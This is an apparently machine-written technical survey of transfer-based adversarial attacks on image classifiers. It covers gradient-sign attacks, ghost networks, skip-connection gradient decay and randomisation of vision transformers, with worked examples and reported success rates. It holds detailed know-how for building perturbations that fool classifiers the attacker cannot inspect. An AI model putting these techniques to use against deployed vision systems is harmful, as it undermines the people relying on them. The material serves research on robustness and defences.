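# Modifying the Surrogate Model to Improve Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks

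## Transfer attacks and how gradients pass through a surrogate network

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person notices little or no change. The attacker usually finds the alteration using the classifier's gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a change in each pixel. Computing these gradients requires access to the model's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the target classifier's parameters, because they compute the image on another classifier and then present it to the target.

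Transfer attacks can work because classifiers share mistakes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that an image made against one network often misleads others, even those with a different architecture or a separate training set. Transfer attacks succeed much less often than direct attacks, and many papers try to narrow the gap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred methods. Most of them change the attack algorithm, the input image or the loss. A smaller group changes the network the attacker uses to compute the image, or the way gradients pass back through it.

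### The threat model

The surrogate model, which some papers call the source model, is the network the attacker holds. The target model, or victim, is the network under attack. The attacker can read every parameter of the surrogate and compute any gradient on it, but cannot see the target's parameters or gradients.

Other attacks also work without access to the target's internals. Score-based attacks search for an adversarial image using the target's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks use only its final label, but both must query the target. A transfer attacker sends no queries, only the finished image. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Skip Connections Matter* that heavy querying is slow and may also expose the attack. In their experiments, as is usual, every surrogate and target was trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.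 The attacker therefore has, in effect, the target's training data and list of labels.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target gives a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet because many of its categories are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) complained in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that untargeted attacks may produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The figures in this section are for untargeted attacks.

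The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value $i$, a constraint called the max-norm or $\ell_\infty$ bound. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less on the 0–255 scale because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. Later work kept the limit of 16, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still uses 16/255.

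The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial images made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies, including images it would have misclassified without the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, excluded such images by using only those that all their models classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, three attacks of very different strength score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained target (one that learned from adversarial images so as to resist them). These similar scores seem to reflect the target's ordinary error rate rather than three equally good attacks.

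### The base attacks

A base attack is the algorithm that turns gradients into a perturbation. Changes to the surrogate don't alter this algorithm, so the same base attack can run with or without them. The classifier's loss $J(x, y)$ is high when the model does badly on image $x$ with true label $y$, and the attacker wants to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does so in one step:

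$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function follows from the limit ε on how much each pixel can change. If the loss were linear in the pixels with weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ would change it by $w \cdot \eta$. With every $|\eta_i|$ capped at ε, the loss increases most when every pixel changes by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and a 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 of them, so a change too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

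The iterative version, I-FGSM (also called the basic iterative method), comes from Kurakin and colleagues. It takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within the perturbation budget. Later papers usually set $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, most often with $T = 10$.

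Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, has nearly the same update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)))$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects the image onto the set of allowed images, which under a max-norm budget means clipping. In practice, PGD is distinctive because it normally starts from a random point inside the budget and may take steps larger than $\varepsilon/T$.

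Much of the later work uses two refinements as base attacks. MI-FGSM, from Dong and colleagues, adds momentum by keeping a running total $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$ and stepping along the sign of the total. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) proposed VMI-FGSM, which adds a correction to each gradient before it enters the total. The correction is the average gradient at random nearby images minus the gradient at the image itself, both measured at the previous step. With the paper's setting of 20 neighbours, VMI-FGSM needs about 21 gradient computations per step, compared with one for MI-FGSM.

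### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

Wu and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, with 5,000 ImageNet images and ε = 16/255. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of the images when they tested it on ResNet-152 itself. On Inception-v3, a network of a different design, the same images succeeded 26.6% of the time. The 2026 benchmark has the same pattern with a smaller surrogate, ResNet-50. Its success rates, in per cent, with ViT standing for a vision transformer:

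| Base attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |

I-FGSM is twice as successful as FGSM on the surrogate but less successful on other networks. Dong and colleagues described this in 2017 as overfitting, with the image being trained, the surrogate as the only training example and the target as the test set. Different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and each network has its own small regions of error. An iterative attack moves the image into whichever region raises the surrogate's loss fastest. As evidence, Dong and colleagues showed that I-FGSM's success on other networks fell steadily as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed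 high.

Dong and colleagues note that FGSM and momentum attacks may transfer better than plain iterative attacks partly because their perturbations are larger within the same limit ε. With ten steps of size ε/10, a pixel reaches that limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A pixel that goes up five times and down five times ends where it began. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, and momentum reduces the sign changes, so both produce larger perturbations overall.

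What should transfer, then? Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, so that a perturbation works on a second model whenever it has a positive dot product with that model's loss gradient. For a small step this can be written out. If $g_s$ is the surrogate's gradient and $g_t$ the target's, an FGSM step on the surrogate changes the target's loss by roughly

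$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i}) \, g_{t,i}$$

Perturbing a pixel increases the target's loss where the two gradients agree in sign and decreases it where they disagree. The surrogate's exact gradient is the best one-step guide to the surrogate's own loss, but it may not be the best guide to the target's gradient $g_t$. A deliberately inexact gradient could agree in sign with $g_t$ on more pixels, and methods that alter the backward pass depend on this possibility.

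### The gradient as a product

A network computes its output in layers, $z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_l$, each a function of the one before. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the image is a product with one factor per layer:

$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\right)^{\top} \cdots \left(\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial z_{l-1}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_l}$$

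Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, starting with the gradient of the loss at the output and multiplying by one layer's derivative at a time until it reaches the pixels. Anyone who controls the software can replace any factor with something else.

Convolutions and fully connected layers contribute their weight matrices to the gradient product, and these are the same for every image. The ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, contributes a mask that depends on the image. Its derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so no gradient passes back through a unit whose input was negative. A layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$ contributes the factor $W^\top D$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the mask's ones and zeros.

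Max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window, masks the gradient more heavily. In a 2×2 window holding 3, 1, 0 and 2, the forward pass keeps the 3, and the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that position and none to the other three. With non-overlapping 2×2 windows, three quarters of the entries in the layer's derivative are therefore zero. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, call both effects gradient truncation and argue that it damages transfer. They describe the truncated gradient as imprecise, which is a little misleading because it is the correct gradient for the surrogate at that exact image. The problem for transfer is that a unit just below zero in the surrogate contributes nothing to the attack, though its counterpart in the target may be active.

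Residual networks such as ResNet add a second route. In the block that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced, a skip connection carries the input $z$ past a few layers (the residual module, $F$) and adds it to their output, giving $z + F(z)$. The derivative of that sum is 1 plus the derivative of $F$, where 1 means the identity matrix. For three blocks in a row the product is

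$$\left(1 + \frac{\partial F_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

This product expands into eight terms, one for each way of going through or around the three modules. One of the terms is 1, for the path where no weights or masks act on the gradient as it passes back.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* that the formula is exact for blocks with an identity skip connection and nothing after the addition. It is an approximation for the original ResNet, which applies another ReLU after the addition and so masks the gradient through both the skip connection and the residual branch. A few blocks also change the size of the feature map and so have no identity skip connection.

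### A toy block

A block small enough to work by hand shows all of this, and the methods in later sections can act on it too. It has the ResNet form without the final ReLU:

$$u = z + B \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad h = Az$$

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input is $z = (1, 1)$, where the two numbers represent pixels. The hidden values are $h = (1 - 2,\; 1 + 1) = (-1, 2)$, ReLU turns them into $(0, 2)$, and multiplying by $B$ gives $(0, -4)$. Adding the input back gives the output $u = (1, -3)$. Suppose the loss gradient at the output is $(1, 1)$, so a small increase in either output raises the loss by the same amount.

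On the way back, the skip connection hands $(1, 1)$ to the input unchanged. The residual module takes three steps. Multiplying $(1, 1)$ by $B^\top$ gives $(1, -2)$. The ReLU mask is $(0, 1)$, because only the second hidden value was positive, and it leaves $(0, -2)$. Multiplying by $A^\top$ gives $(-2, -2)$. The two routes sum to the ordinary input gradient:

$$(1, 1) + (-2, -2) = (-1, -1)$$

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD use only the signs of this gradient. Both signs are negative, so the attacks lower both pixels. This is the right direction for the surrogate, since a step of 0.1 changes the input to $(0.9, 0.9)$ and the output to $(0.9, -2.7)$, which raises the sum of the outputs from −2 to −1.8.

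The result is close, however. The skip connection alone would raise both pixels and the residual module alone would lower them, and the module determines the sign because its values are twice as large. The mask has also removed an entry of 1 at the first hidden unit. The attack keeps only the signs of the final gradient, so a change to the backward pass that turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(-1, -4)$ has no effect on a single step here, whereas one that flips a sign reverses the attack on that pixel. Magnitudes do matter deep inside a real network, because earlier layers mix the entries before the attack takes the sign. They also matter for MI-FGSM, which adds up gradients across steps before taking the sign.

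### Where an attacker can intervene

*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) classifies methods that alter the surrogate as "model modification" and describes their purpose as avoiding overfitting to one specific network. These methods can alter the forward pass, the backward pass alone, or the surrogate's training before the attack begins.

A change to the forward pass alters the values the network computes. In the toy block, the attacker might randomly rescale $z$ on the skip connection or drop a hidden value. This changes the output, the loss and possibly the ReLU mask, so the resulting gradient is the true gradient of a slightly different network. Ghost networks, which are randomly perturbed copies of a trained model that exist only during the attack, work this way.

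Changing only the backward pass leaves $h = (-1, 2)$, $u = (1, -3)$ and the loss unchanged but replaces one factor in the chain-rule product. The skip gradient method shrinks the residual module's share, and linear backpropagation (LinBP) ignores the ReLU mask. The result may not be the gradient of any function, so the usual argument that a small step along it must raise the surrogate's loss no longer applies. These changes take little computation. Wu and colleagues note that the skip gradient method adds one multiplication each time the gradient passes through a residual module.

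Training changes $A$ and $B$ themselves, after which the attacker can use ordinary forward and backward passes with any base attack. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) took this approach explicitly, searching for better surrogates and testing them with existing attacks. Adversarial training is another way to build such a surrogate. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the parameters are trained to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget, rather than on the clean image as in ordinary training. Training the network takes computing time, unless someone has already published a suitable one.

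## Ghost networks made by perturbing dropout and skip connections

An image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one, so transfer attackers often compute their images on an ensemble of surrogates. This takes a lot of computation, because someone has to train networks that are accurate but differ from one another, and every step of the attack needs a gradient from each of them. Competition entries rarely combined more than ten. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2020, first posted in 2018), Li, Bai and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs only one trained network, which the attacker randomly damages in a different way at each step. Each damaged copy is a ghost network, which the attacker never stores or trains. Li and colleagues call the damage erosion and its strength, written Λ, the magnitude of erosion.

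### Dropout erosion

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's values to zero, so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Li and colleagues use it during the attack, and in places where the trained network never had it. If a layer computes $f_l(x_l)$, the eroded layer computes

$$g_l(x_l) = f_l\left(\frac{r_l \odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda)$$

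Each entry of $r_l$ is 1 with probability $1-\Lambda$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, so $\Lambda$ is the expected fraction of the layer's input values that are set to zero. Dividing by $1-\Lambda$ preserves the layer's expected input. With $\Lambda = 0$ there is no erosion. The backward pass uses the same mask $r_l$ and factor $1/(1-\Lambda)$.

Without its skip connection, the module of the toy block from the previous section is a small non-residual network. For the input $(1, 1)$, its hidden values were $(-1, 2)$ and its input gradient was $(-2, -2)$. Suppose Λ is 0.5, far larger than anyone uses, and the mask drops the second pixel. The first pixel doubles, so the input becomes $(2, 0)$ and the hidden values become $(2, 2)$. Both hidden units are now active, so ReLU doesn't block any of the gradient, and the layers pass back $(-1, -4)$. Multiplying by the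 dropout factors $(2, 0)$ gives an input gradient of $(-2, 0)$, so the dropped pixel gets no gradient on this pass. But the first hidden unit, which ReLU had masked in the trained network, now affects the gradient. Li and colleagues don't make this argument, but undoing some of the gradient truncation in this way could be one reason erosion helps.

Li and colleagues insert dropout at every block. In their preliminary experiments, enabling only a network's existing dropout layers did not improve transfer.

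### Skip connection erosion

For residual networks, Li and colleagues leave the residual modules alone and rescale the skip connections. The block $z + F(z)$ becomes

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

with one random number per block, drawn uniformly from the interval. The network was trained with plain identity skips, and the random factors come in only during the attack. In the full toy block, skip erosion gives an input gradient of $\lambda(1,1) + (-2,-2)$, which is $(\lambda - 2, \lambda - 2)$. With Λ = 0.22, the value that Li and colleagues use for ResNet-50, each entry lies between −1.22 and −0.78. Both signs stay negative whatever the draw, so eroding one block changes nothing for an attack that uses only signs.

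The effect builds up with depth. For three blocks, the gradient product is now

$$\left(\lambda_3 + \frac{\partial F_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(\lambda_2 + \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(\lambda_1 + \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

In a network with three residual modules, each of the eight paths has a weight equal to the product of the random factors on the skip connections it uses. The path through all three modules uses no skip connections, so it has no random factor, while the path that bypasses all three has weight $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3$.

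ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks. With Λ = 0.22, each factor has mean 1 and variance $\Lambda^2/3 \approx 0.0161$. If the 16 factors are independent, the weight of the all-skip path has mean 1 and variance $(1.0161)^{16} - 1 \approx 0.29$, or a standard deviation of about 0.54. This weight is between 0.5 and 1.5 in about seven ghosts in ten, and above 2 in roughly one in twenty. For a path that uses only four of the skips, the standard deviation is about 0.26. Skip erosion therefore mainly changes the weight of the shortest paths through the network. The skip gradient method shifts the same balance by a fixed amount, and only in the backward pass. The factors in skip erosion also rescale the activations in the forward pass, which changes some ReLU masks in later layers.

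### The longitudinal ensemble

A standard ensemble attack on ten models needs ten gradients at every step, so a ten-step attack needs 100 gradient computations. In what Li and colleagues call a longitudinal ensemble, the attacker draws a new ghost at each step and computes one gradient on it. Ten steps use ten ghosts and ten gradient computations, as many as an ordinary ten-step attack on the unmodified surrogate. Generating the random numbers adds almost no computation.

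Each ghost updates the image produced by the previous step, so the ghosts' effects combine in the image. In a sign attack such as I-FGSM, this works rather like a vote on each pixel's direction. Li and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 scale and take ten steps of size 1, so a pixel ends at the limit only if at least nine of the ten ghosts push it in the same direction. MI-FGSM also carries gradients from earlier ghosts forward in its running total. An attack can combine the two kinds of ensemble by averaging several ghosts at each step and replacing all of them at the next.

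### Choosing the erosion and measuring diversity

A useful ensemble needs members that are individually accurate and different from one another. Stronger erosion makes the members more different but less accurate. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the erosion strength Λ on the ImageNet validation set and chose, for each network, the value that reduced accuracy by about 10%.

| Network | Kind of erosion | Λ |
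|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | dropout | 0.006 |
| Inception-v4 | dropout | 0.012 |
| ResNet-50 | skip | 0.22 |
| ResNet-101 | skip | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | skip | 0.12 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | skip | 0.08 |

Inception-v3 can lose only about six values in a thousand at each layer before its accuracy falls that far. Deeper ResNets tolerate less erosion per block, and the path calculation suggests this is because the disturbance accumulates across blocks. The all-skip weight has a standard deviation of about 0.57 with 33 blocks at Λ = 0.16 and 0.52 with 50 blocks at Λ = 0.12, close to the 0.54 for ResNet-50. The accuracy rule seems to have led to nearly the same total disturbance in all three ResNets.

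An attacker can apply this rule without access to a target, but the rule is based on ordinary accuracy, and the Λ that lowers accuracy by 10% may not be the one that transfers best. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, lists the need for model-specific tuning and possible variation between runs among the method's weaknesses. The table supports the first point, since Λ differs by a factor of almost 40 between networks.

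To measure how different the ghosts were, Li and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s separately and made three ghosts from one of them. They then compared the output probabilities of every pair of networks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(X \| Y) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(X \| Z) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Y \| Z), \qquad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(X + Y)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' probabilities for an image and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the two networks agree exactly. Averaged over the validation images, the ghosts differed from one another about as much as the separately trained networks did, or more.

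This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks can give different probabilities because they have learned different things or because noise was added to one of them, and the divergence doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also compares outputs, whereas an attack depends on input gradients. In the same paper, Li and colleagues made a direct comparison by running I-FGSM on three fixed ghosts of one ResNet-50 and on three separately trained ResNet-50s, averaging three gradients per step in both cases. Attacks using the ghosts succeeded 28.9% of the time, and those using the trained networks 33.6%. The same number of trained networks therefore worked better, so the advantage of ghosts has to come from using more of them.

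### Results with one surrogate

Li and colleagues tested on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine of their networks classified correctly. Six networks had ordinary training and three had adversarial training. The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, of images made on ResNet-50 against the other eight networks. The rates are low partly because ε is 8, half the usual budget.

| Gradient taken from | Different ghosts | Gradient computations | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
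|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 10 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| One ghost, kept throughout | 1 | 10 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| A new ghost at each step | 10 | 10 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghosts, averaged at each step | 10 | 100 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghosts, averaged at each step | 100 | 100 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

Attacks on a single ghost network transfer about half as well as attacks on the model it came from. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ghost's lower accuracy. Another reason is probably that ten steps on one ghost fit the image to that ghost's random factors, which no target shares. Using a different ghost at each step prevents this and raises I-FGSM's success rate from 8.4% to 23.4%, still with ten gradient computations.

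Variety also matters when the attacker can use more computation. The last two rows use the same amount, but replacing the ten ghosts at each step adds 7.1 points to I-FGSM. Going from ten gradients to 100 while keeping the same ten ghosts adds only 5.4. The ablation doesn't test an unmodified surrogate with 100 gradients, which could be averaged over nearby images, for example, so it doesn't show that ghosts are the best use of the extra computation.

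The gains are smaller for Inception-v3, which is eroded by dropout. I-FGSM rises from 5.3% on the base model to 6.3% with a new ghost at each step and 12.3% with 100 ghosts. With 100 ghosts, ResNet-152 reaches 60.1%, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both reach 35.9%. The 60.1% figure is doubtful because I-FGSM results on the three ResNets are otherwise very similar, and Li and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

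### Ghosts against trained ensembles

The best support for the method's main claim comes from comparing three separately trained ResNet-50s with a single ResNet-50 that has three new ghosts at each step, or 30 in all. Both attacks use three gradients per step. With MI-FGSM, the single network with its ghosts succeeds 52.5% of the time, against 46.8% for the three trained networks. (The paper's text puts the gap at 6.70 points, but the figures in its table differ by 5.7.) Making ghosts from all three trained networks gives 54.3%, so training two more networks adds less than two points. These averages appear to include attacks on ResNet-50 itself, which nearly always succeed, so they are somewhat higher than the transfer rate alone.

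Three copies of one architecture are a rather weak ensemble, however. Li and colleagues also attacked five different networks at once and tested on a sixth. With ResNet-50 held out, MI-FGSM succeeded 79.3% of the time without erosion and 87.1% of the time with ghost networks. The gain was between 7 and 12.5 percentage points across the six choices of held-out network. These results suggest that attackers who have several good models should still use them all, and erode them too.

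In their final test, Li and colleagues reran the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial attack competition. The winning entry, by Dong and colleagues, had used momentum on an ensemble of eight networks. Li and colleagues added ghost networks to it and tested it against the three best defences from the competition, with ε drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. The average success rate rose from 33.57% to 39.59%. It rose by 9.1 and 7.8 percentage points against two of the defences, but only from 13.6% to 14.8% against the strongest.

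### Targeted attacks and a conflicting result

Differences between methods are easier to see in targeted attacks, which are harder. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) reimplemented skip erosion on ResNet-50 with the recommended Λ. Their baseline combined momentum with random resizing and translation of the image, using ε = 16/255 and 400 steps. Adding ghost networks raised the targeted success rate from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16, from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. Their own method, which steers the image towards regions where the loss is flat, reached 33.2% on Inception-v3 by itself and 49.7% with ghost networks, so the two methods don't simply duplicate each other.

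Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, got the opposite result. They also ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50, adding ghosts to a baseline that randomly resizes the image. The baseline averaged 42.0% over 16 target models, and adding ghosts lowered this to 29.7%. The choice of target models may partly explain the difference, since Su and colleagues included six transformers, while Qin and colleagues tested on three convolutional networks. The computation may also differ. Su and colleagues normally average five gradients per step, but they describe the ghost attack as using one new model per step, with extra steps to make up for it. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side, so it remains unclear whether ghosts reliably help a targeted attack that already randomises its input.

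### Randomly removing parameters

Su and colleagues' own method randomises the surrogate's parameters. This differs from sampling whole sets of weights around a trained solution, which is a way of building a surrogate before the attack. They first measured how much an adversarial image depends on particular parameters. They scored the importance of each parameter $\theta_i$ as $\theta_i^2$ times the second derivative of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the parameter were zero. A standard attack with random resizing made ResNet-50 itself predict the chosen label 98.2% of the time. This rate was unchanged after they removed the least important 0.5% of parameters, but fell to 16.0% after they removed the most important 0.5%.

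They conclude that such images rely too heavily on a few parameters, which other networks won't share. Some of the drop may come from damage to the network, since a classifier that has lost its most important parameters may no longer classify any image properly. Su and colleagues saw a related problem when they masked important parameters during the attack, and transfer success fell to 0.2% at 1% masking.

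Random removal avoids this. At each step, the attack sets every parameter in the chosen layers to zero with a small probability $p$, computes a gradient, and draws a new mask for the next one. Su and colleagues argue that averaging over masks amounts to lowering

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss, the quantity the attacker wants to make small. The added term penalises reliance on important parameters. The derivation is loose, because it drops a first-order term on the ground that $p$ is small, and that term shrinks with $p$ no faster than the penalty they keep. The same expansion is actually cleaner for skip erosion. The factors $\lambda_l$ have mean exactly 1, so the first-order term vanishes, leaving the attack loss plus $\frac{\Lambda^2}{6}\sum_l \partial^2\mathcal{L}/\partial\lambda_l^2$.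 To this order, an attack on a stream of ghosts prefers images that keep working when the skip weights change.

For ResNet-50, average targeted success over the 16 targets rose with $p$ to a peak of 72.4% at $p = 0.05$, then fell. Su and colleagues also found that as $p$ increased, the pruned networks' outputs differed steadily more and their accuracy fell. Li and colleagues' accuracy rule is based on the same trade-off, but Su and colleagues measured its effect on transfer directly. Success was 72.1% when they removed parameters only from the normalisation layers and 65.1% when they removed them only from the convolutions.

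The largest gains came on transformer targets, where images made on ResNet-50 succeeded 45.0% of the time on average, against 33.3% for the best competing method. Untargeted attacks left little room for improvement, as existing methods already averaged about 98%. The results also bear on the worry about inconsistent runs, because Su and colleagues' attack draws at least as many random numbers as a ghost attack does, yet the error margins they report in their main comparisons are at most two points.

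### Randomising attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Each of its blocks has an attention module, in which every token collects information from the others, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The attention module has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes an attention map, the set of weights that determine how much each token takes from every other. Both modules have skip connections, but recent work has randomised the modules themselves.

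In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that randomly dropping a few attention blocks during the attack improved transfer, but dropping many harmed it. They then replaced dropping with random weighting, which multiplies each entry of an attention map by a separate random number from $U[1-d, 1+d]$ and applies the softmax function again so that each row sums to one. The interval has the same form as the one for ghost networks, but $d$ is 25 or 30, more than a hundred times Li and colleagues' Λ for ResNet-50, so about half the entries change sign before the softmax.

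Scaling the attention maps and applying a second softmax may damage the surrogate less than expected, because Ren and colleagues do this in only five of the twelve blocks of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and the entries are small to begin with. In a map over 197 tokens, the average entry is about 0.005, or 0.13 after multiplying by 26. Rows with evenly spread attention therefore come out of the second softmax nearly uniform, and only rows concentrated on a few tokens get pushed to extremes. The method may work largely by erasing detail in the maps.

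With MI-FGSM on ViT-B and ε = 16, random weighting raised the average attack success rate on convolutional targets from 50.2% to 78.4%, while plain dropout in the same blocks reached 58.9%. Ren and colleagues think dropout discards too much information. They also found that the random weights shrink the gradient flowing back through the attention maps, so some of the benefit may come from the backward pass, which other transformer methods alter directly.

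Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tried several kinds of randomness on the same surrogate. One sets random entries of the attention scores to zero before the softmax. As the fraction of zeroed entries increased to 0.4, success on the surrogate hardly changed, while transfer rose and then fell, peaking at a different fraction for each target. Another shuffles the attention maps among the heads, so that each head's values are weighted by another head's map. More shuffling generally improved transfer until all the heads were permuted in half the layers.

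Liu and colleagues' third kind of randomness is close to dropout erosion. It replaces each feed-forward module with the average of up to five copies, each with its own dropout mask. Transfer improved with more copies and was best at a drop rate of 0.3, which is 50 times the rate Li and colleagues could use on Inception-v3. Liu and colleagues attribute the tolerance for this higher rate to transformers often being trained with dropout in these modules, and averaging several copies also cancels some of the noise.

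The complete attack raised average success from 54.1% to 86.9% across eight targets, one of which was the surrogate. Randomness doesn't account for all of this gain, because the attack also learns which operations to apply in each block and adds extra tokens trained to make the surrogate more robust. In a separate test, adding 400 of these tokens, fitted to each image, alone raised the average from 54.1% to 68.3%.

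## The skip gradient method for networks with skip connections

Skip erosion randomly changes the weight of the short paths through a residual network. In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), Wu and colleagues concluded that gradients from short paths transfer better than gradients from long ones. They proposed the skip gradient method, which reduces the gradient from every residual module by a fixed factor and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

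### Bypassing residual modules in ResNet-18

Their first experiment used ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks, as the surrogate and VGG-19, which has no skip connections, as the target. They ran I-FGSM on 5,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale and restricted the gradient's path through the last three blocks. Bypassing the last two residual modules raised the transfer success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. The path through all three modules gave the worst result.

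Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, an extended version of the same work, that attack success also falls if the gradient uses only the skip connections. They attribute this to a lack of information about the input. The experiment covers only one pair of networks, but it suggests that an attacker should weaken the gradient from the residual modules without removing it.

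### Decaying the residual gradient

The skip gradient method does this with a decay factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. For three residual blocks, the gradient product becomes

$$\left(1 + \gamma\frac{\partial F_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1 + \gamma\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1 + \gamma\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

The attacker runs the forward pass as usual. On the way back, they multiply the gradient by γ each time it comes out of a residual module, then add it to the gradient from the skip connection. One can also write the block as

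$$z + \gamma F(z) + (1-\gamma)\,[F(z)]$$

where the backward pass treats the square bracket as a constant. The output is still $z + F(z)$, but its derivative is now 1 plus γ times the derivative of $F$. Setting γ = 1 gives back the ordinary gradient. A smaller γ also shrinks the gradient as a whole, which makes no difference to attacks that use only its sign, or to MI-FGSM, which normalises each gradient.

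Writing $a_i$ for the derivative of the module $F_i$, the product expands into eight terms, one for each path:

$$1 + \gamma(a_3 + a_2 + a_1) + \gamma^2(a_3a_2 + a_3a_1 + a_2a_1) + \gamma^3 a_3a_2a_1$$

A path that crosses $k$ residual modules has weight $\gamma^k$. If all eight paths had gradients of equal size, their shares of the total weight would be as follows.

| Modules crossed | Number of paths | Weight of each path | Share, γ = 1 | Share, γ = 0.5 | Share, γ = 0.2 |
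|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 3 | γ | 37.5% | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 3 | γ² | 37.5% | 22.2% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 1 | γ³ | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

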